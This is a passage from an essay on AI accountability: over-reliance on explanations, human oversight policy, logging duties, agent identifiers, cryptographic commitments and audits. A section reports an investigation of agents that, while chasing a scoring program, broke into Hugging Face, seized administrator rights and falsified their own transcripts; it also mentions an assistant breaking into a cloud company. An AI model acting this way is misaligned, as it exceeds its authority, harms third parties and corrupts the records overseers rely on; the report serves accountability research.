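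The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations did not significantly change this.

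Language models can produce fluent explanations, which seems to make over-reliance more likely. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and co-authors found that a model's explanations made people rely on its answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Mark Steyvers and co-authors found in the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Similarly, an employee who reads three careful paragraphs about why a driver's story isn't credible may well believe them even if they are wrong.

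### How over-reliance harms the person affected

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. It can increase even while overall accuracy improves. Suppose the program recommends 100 suspensions, 80 of cheats and 20 of honest drivers. Without explanations, an employee confirms 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 mistaken ones. With persuasive explanations, she confirms 78 of the correct ones and 16 of the mistaken ones. She now makes 82 correct decisions instead of 80, but suspends six more honest drivers.

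| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats suspended | 70 | 78 |
| Honest drivers suspended | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 80 | 82 |

The company could truthfully announce that explanations had made its reviewers more accurate, even though six more honest drivers would have lost their work. A study of explanations therefore has to include cases where the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but it tested only correct advice, so a hospital can't learn from it whether explanations would help doctors reject a mistaken diagnosis.

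People rely too much on AI recommendations partly out of carelessness, but also because checking them takes effort. An explanation often gives people a reason to agree without making the check easier. To test this, Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, because following a marked path was much easier than finding one. They did not help in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could follow a marked path. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a correct answer.

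Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions only if they help people verify the advice. This is harder for a trust decision than for a path through a maze, which an employee can check by looking at it. Reading that a detour flag contributed 50 points doesn't let her check whether the flag was right. A link to the trip's route and that day's road closures would help her far more. Kim and co-authors' experiment supports this, because people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

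### Conditions that made reviewers better

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found two changes that seemed to help. When people had to estimate the price before they saw the model, those who saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers told people that an apartment was unusual, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't. The company could copy both changes by asking its employee to judge the driver's file before she sees the score, and by alerting her when the file resembles few past cases. Estimating apartment prices is very different from judging fraud, though, so the company would need to test whether these changes help its own reviewers.

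Bansal and colleagues tried explaining both possible answers when the AI was unsure of its recommendation. People then agreed with those recommendations less often, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Making reviewers doubt a recommendation is useful only if they can find the right answer themselves.

Explanations can also help people examine a program as a whole. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that estimated a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients had survived more often in the training data only because hospitals had treated them aggressively in intensive care. A doctor who learned that asthma had lowered a patient's estimated risk would have good reason to object. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that treated a priest's visit as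 a strong sign that a patient in intensive care would soon die. Its predictions could go wrong if priests began visiting at other times.

In both cases, a person with medical knowledge could recognise a bad rule from a plain description of it. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial had to infer something similar from highlighted images while diagnosing a series of patients, which may be why so few did. A company might therefore get more from explanations by having a few experts study the program's rules at leisure than by sending every reviewer an attribution with each case.

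### Whether human oversight excuses a bad system

Legislators often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a human to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, as the experiments on over-reliance suggest, and that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can admit that its software makes mistakes and still use it, on the grounds that an employee will catch them. If the employee then misses one, the agency and the software company can blame her, as happens to the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

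Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using such a system, the agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency should not go ahead without approval. By this standard, the ride-hailing company would have to show how many wrongful suspensions its employee prevents, not just that she confirms each suspension.

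This objection to human reviewers is convincing when they have only the program's information, but less so when they can gather new evidence. In most of the experiments, the participants and the AI had the same text or much the same facts about a case, so the participants could add only their own judgement. An employee who phones the driver can learn that the road was closed, which she could not have learned from the score. Giving her time for such calls costs the company far more than providing an explanation.

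## How records, tests and outside audits can supply what explanations do not

A reviewer can find out about the closed road by phoning the driver, but she can't learn from the call which version of the program made the decision. Suppose a driver whose only mark against her is a low rating lost her work at a score of 60. The company later notices that the weight on a low rating has drifted from 10 to 50, and restores it. When the driver then asks for an explanation, the company runs its explanation software on the corrected program, which gives her 20 points and would have let her keep working. The explanation accurately describes the corrected program, but not the version that gave her 60.

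To hold the company to account, people also need to know what data the program had, what it had permission to do, who approved the decision and how often such decisions are wrong. An explanation of the program's reasoning contains none of this. The first three have to come from records made at the time, and the error rate has to come from checking many decisions afterwards.

### Logs and the duty to keep them

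An event log is a record that software writes automatically as it runs. For the driver with all three marks, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Program version | Weights of 3 March | Which rule produced the score |
| Inputs | Detour flag from one identified trip, low rating, new account | Which fact to check |
| Result | Score 90, threshold 60 | Whether the program followed its rule |
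| Permission | May suspend for seven days without approval | Whether the program exceeded its authority |
| Approval | One named employee, after nine seconds | Who has to answer, and how closely she looked |

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act contains the main legal duty to keep such records. It requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act lists minimum contents for only one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Other high-risk systems need only log events relevant to three purposes: detecting risks and major changes, monitoring by the developer after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use. Helping someone contest a decision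 is not among these purposes, so a company could comply without recording the nine seconds.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as credit and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. It therefore also delays Articles 19 and 26, which require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

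Six months is a short time to keep logs. The Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026 for suspensions that began in 2018, and a company that had deleted its logs after six months would have had little to show an investigator. But a ride-hailing log also records where drivers and passengers went, and the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A ride-hailing company could reasonably keep the full entry for each suspension until the time limit for suing has passed, and delete most of the rest early.

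Regulators can demand the logs from developers, but the AI Act gives the driver no right to see them. She would have to request her personal data under the GDPR or ask a court to order disclosure.

A complete technical log can still miss what went wrong between people and software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that companies usually log inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. If the reviewer thought a colleague had already checked for road closures, a log of scores and clicks would record an ordinary approval.

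### Tying an agent to a person or firm

A company's log helps only if the victim knows which company to ask. When Alice's booking assistant broke into the cloud company Z, Z's records might have shown only an unfamiliar internet address. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and co-authors, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The paper compares this with aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. Anyone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to find out whether it has a safety certificate, whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut it down.

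An identifier doesn't show what the agent had permission to do. Tobin South and co-authors propose delegation records for this purpose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend the protocols that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three tokens, which are signed digital statements that other software can check. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and lists what the user has authorised. Alice's token could allow the agent to book a class and read one document. A service receiving an unusual request could compare it with the token and refuse, and a court could later see that Alice had never authorised a break-in.

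The scheme works best with agents that request access openly. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't have to present a token, and someone running an open-weight model can leave out the identifier. Services could refuse unidentified agents, which would make honest companies adopt the scheme but wouldn't stop a break-in. A permanent identifier would also create a privacy problem, because websites could connect everything a person's agent does. A new identifier for each session would reduce this risk if only the issuer could link it to the user and disclosed the link only under legal rules.

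### Proving that the announced rule was the one applied

The company writes its own logs, so it could change them. It could also tell a court that the threshold had always been 60 when it was 20 on the day of the suspension. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and co-authors propose a way to detect this without making the company publish its formula.

They use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find two texts that produce the same string. On 1 January the company computes

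c = H(rule, r)

where H is the hash function, "rule" is the text of the formula with its threshold, and r is a long random number. It publishes c and keeps the rule and r secret. If a driver sues in June, the company gives the court both, and the court computes the hash again. If it matches c, this is the rule to which the company committed in January. If the company has changed the 20 to a 60, the result will be completely different.

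Without the random number, someone who knew everything about the rule except its threshold could find the threshold by computing the hash for every whole number from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

Opening the envelope shows what the rule was, but doesn't show that the company used it on this driver. Kroll and co-authors therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could prove to the driver that the rule it committed to, applied to her three marks, leads to suspension, while keeping the weights secret. It could also prove that the rule has some property, such as ignoring a driver's district.

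Such a proof shows that the company followed its own rule, which may be a bad one. The proof for the driver would be valid even if the road was closed, because it doesn't check whether the detour flag is correct. It would also be valid if the rule used a threshold of 20, which leaves out most of her loss. The company has to publish a single commitment for each period somewhere it can't alter, since otherwise it could prepare several commitments and open the most convenient one. If the program's weights change every night, the company has to publish a new commitment every night. Proofs are practical for a short formula, but for a large language model they take far more computation than the decision itself.

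A company can protect its logs more cheaply by depositing a hash of each day's log with an outside body. It then can't edit an entry later without being noticed. The outside body learns nothing about passengers' journeys, since it never receives the log. But a hash can't show whether an entry was true when it was made, or restore a log that the company has deleted.

### Measuring how often a system is wrong

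No single log entry contains an error rate. An auditor can estimate it by drawing past decisions at random and investigating each one properly. Suppose the company suspended 10,000 drivers last year, and an auditor who examines 400 of them finds that 60 were honest. The estimated share of wrongful suspensions is 60/400, or 15%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

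so between about 1,150 and 1,850 of the 10,000 suspensions were probably wrong. The sample has to be random. Counting successful appeals would leave out every driver who gave up.

The company can describe the same result more flatteringly. If it wrongly suspended 1,500 of the 100,000 honest drivers on its platform, it can truthfully say that it wrongly suspends only 1.5% of honest drivers. A regulator therefore has to specify which rate to report. The regulator also needs a larger sample to check for discrimination. If only 40 of the 400 sampled drivers belong to a minority and six of those 40 were honest, the true rate for that group could be between about 4% and 26%.

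The auditor must also find out who really cheated. An auditor who accepts the company's fraud records will count the suspension of the driver on the closed road as correct. Checking routes, road closures and drivers' accounts takes hours per case, but the auditor needs to check only the cases in the sample.

### What METR could reconstruct from the Hugging Face records

When an incident has one cause and many participants, investigators need to reconstruct it rather than take a sample. The most detailed public example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks marked by a scoring program. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

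The investigators' two main records were a copy of the message board the agents had used, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and complete chains of thought. The investigators could connect a message to the agent that wrote it and read what that agent had been reasoning about at the time. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

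The records were incomplete at first. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents that used the board but did not attack. It later supplied every transcript found by a simple search for the board's name. To check this larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although gaps in their transcripts reduced the share it could see to a little over 90%. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

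To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign each agent several motives, and it recorded an interest in the scoring program for 97 agents, in task solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89, and in helping fellow agents for 21. It classified the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30, though these two motives are hard to tell apart.

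These figures count the reasons that agents wrote down, as classified by GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning is better evidence for long, difficult work than for quick judgements, which supports using it here. But the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and about 5% of the agents involved were GPT-5.6 Sol too. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. One of its searches, for agents that had considered alerting a human, returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. Another, for falsified records, missed an agent already known to have falsified some.

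The investigators could not test an agent's motive by experiment. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so nobody could remove one message from an agent's input and see whether it still joined. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents the test that would best show what influenced the model. Controlled access would let investigators run that test while keeping the model secure.

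Agents falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, the log showed a command that never ran or fake output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a better forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board significantly, but could not rule this out.

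Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including how training had produced this behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of these questions could take weeks or months.

Even the short one used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, and the analysis software wrote more than a thousand pages, too much for three people to check. A ride-hailing agent's file on one driver would be far shorter. Still, a complete record is of little use to a forum that lacks the resources to read it, so logs also need an index that leads from a decision to the few entries that matter.

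### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

The investigators were at OpenAI by invitation. METR took no payment but accepted free computing. OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction judgements, but it stands by its findings. A commenter on the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

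That objection is fair, though without the invitation there would have been no outside account of the transcripts. Legislators can make such invitations unnecessary by requiring independent audits of AI, as Illinois's SB 315 does. How much such an audit reveals depends on what the auditor must measure and who chooses the auditor.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, illustrates the first problem. Employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law doesn't require a test of whether the tool picks the right people, so one that chose applicants at random would do very well. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found that only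 18 had published an audit. The others had not necessarily broken the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses the second problem. Very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, sell it related services around the time of the audit, or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses its auditor, so a strict firm may lose the next contract to a lenient one. If a regulator chose the auditor and the company paid, the pressure to be lenient would largely disappear.

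### Giving reasons instead of explaining the model

A driver who receives logs, proofs and an audit report may still lack a statement of why the decision was right, which she would expect from a court. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that she should get such a statement instead of a technical explanation. Using credit scoring as his example, he says that explanation methods were built for developers, and that giving their raw output to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the lender formally complies but the borrower learns nothing useful. In research he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP.

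Górski distinguishes how people reach a conclusion from how they justify it. A judge has to justify her ruling, however she reached it, by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. If she relied on an expert, she can't just say that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to justify its decision just by citing the score. He wants "justifiable AI", which would require the bank to give the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions and the reasoning that connects them. He argues that European consumer credit law already requires this if courts interpret the right to an explanation broadly.

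Such a letter to the driver might say that her contract allows suspension for deliberately lengthening a trip, that she drove 14 kilometres instead of 9 on 3 March, and that the company knows of no reason for the longer route. This is much easier to contest than 50 points for a detour flag. She can show that the road was closed or argue that the contract requires proof of intent.

The weakness is that the company can write the letter after the program has decided. A driver with the same flag and an older account scores 40 and keeps working, so the detour alone doesn't explain the suspension. The suspended driver's new account made the difference, but the letter never mentions it. Giving reasons restrains a judge because she has to write them before the judgment is final and an appeal court can reject them. It doesn't restrain an employee who is defending a finished decision. Górski suggests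 that language models could write the justifications, with logical rules to limit their errors, but a language model can write a persuasive letter for any suspension, including a wrongful one.

Justification is therefore worth adding to a faithful explanation but is a poor substitute for one. The company should have to write down its reasons before the suspension takes effect, and an auditor should check whether it applies the same reasons to other drivers. The log makes that check possible. Under EU law, the company can't give a justification alone, because the CJEU requires it to explain the procedure "actually applied".

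Cranefield and Oren write that the word "account" has long referred to both a steward's financial account, which an auditor checks against clear standards, and a politician's narrative, which has to persuade an assembly. In their view, an accountable software agent may also have to decide what information to preserve in case someone later asks for it.

The Hugging Face records are evidence against letting an agent keep its own records. According to METR, the agents tampered with their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them to see how the agents had obtained their answers. An agent can usefully add notes on what it was trying to do, but investigators should rely on a log stored on a system that the agent can't change.
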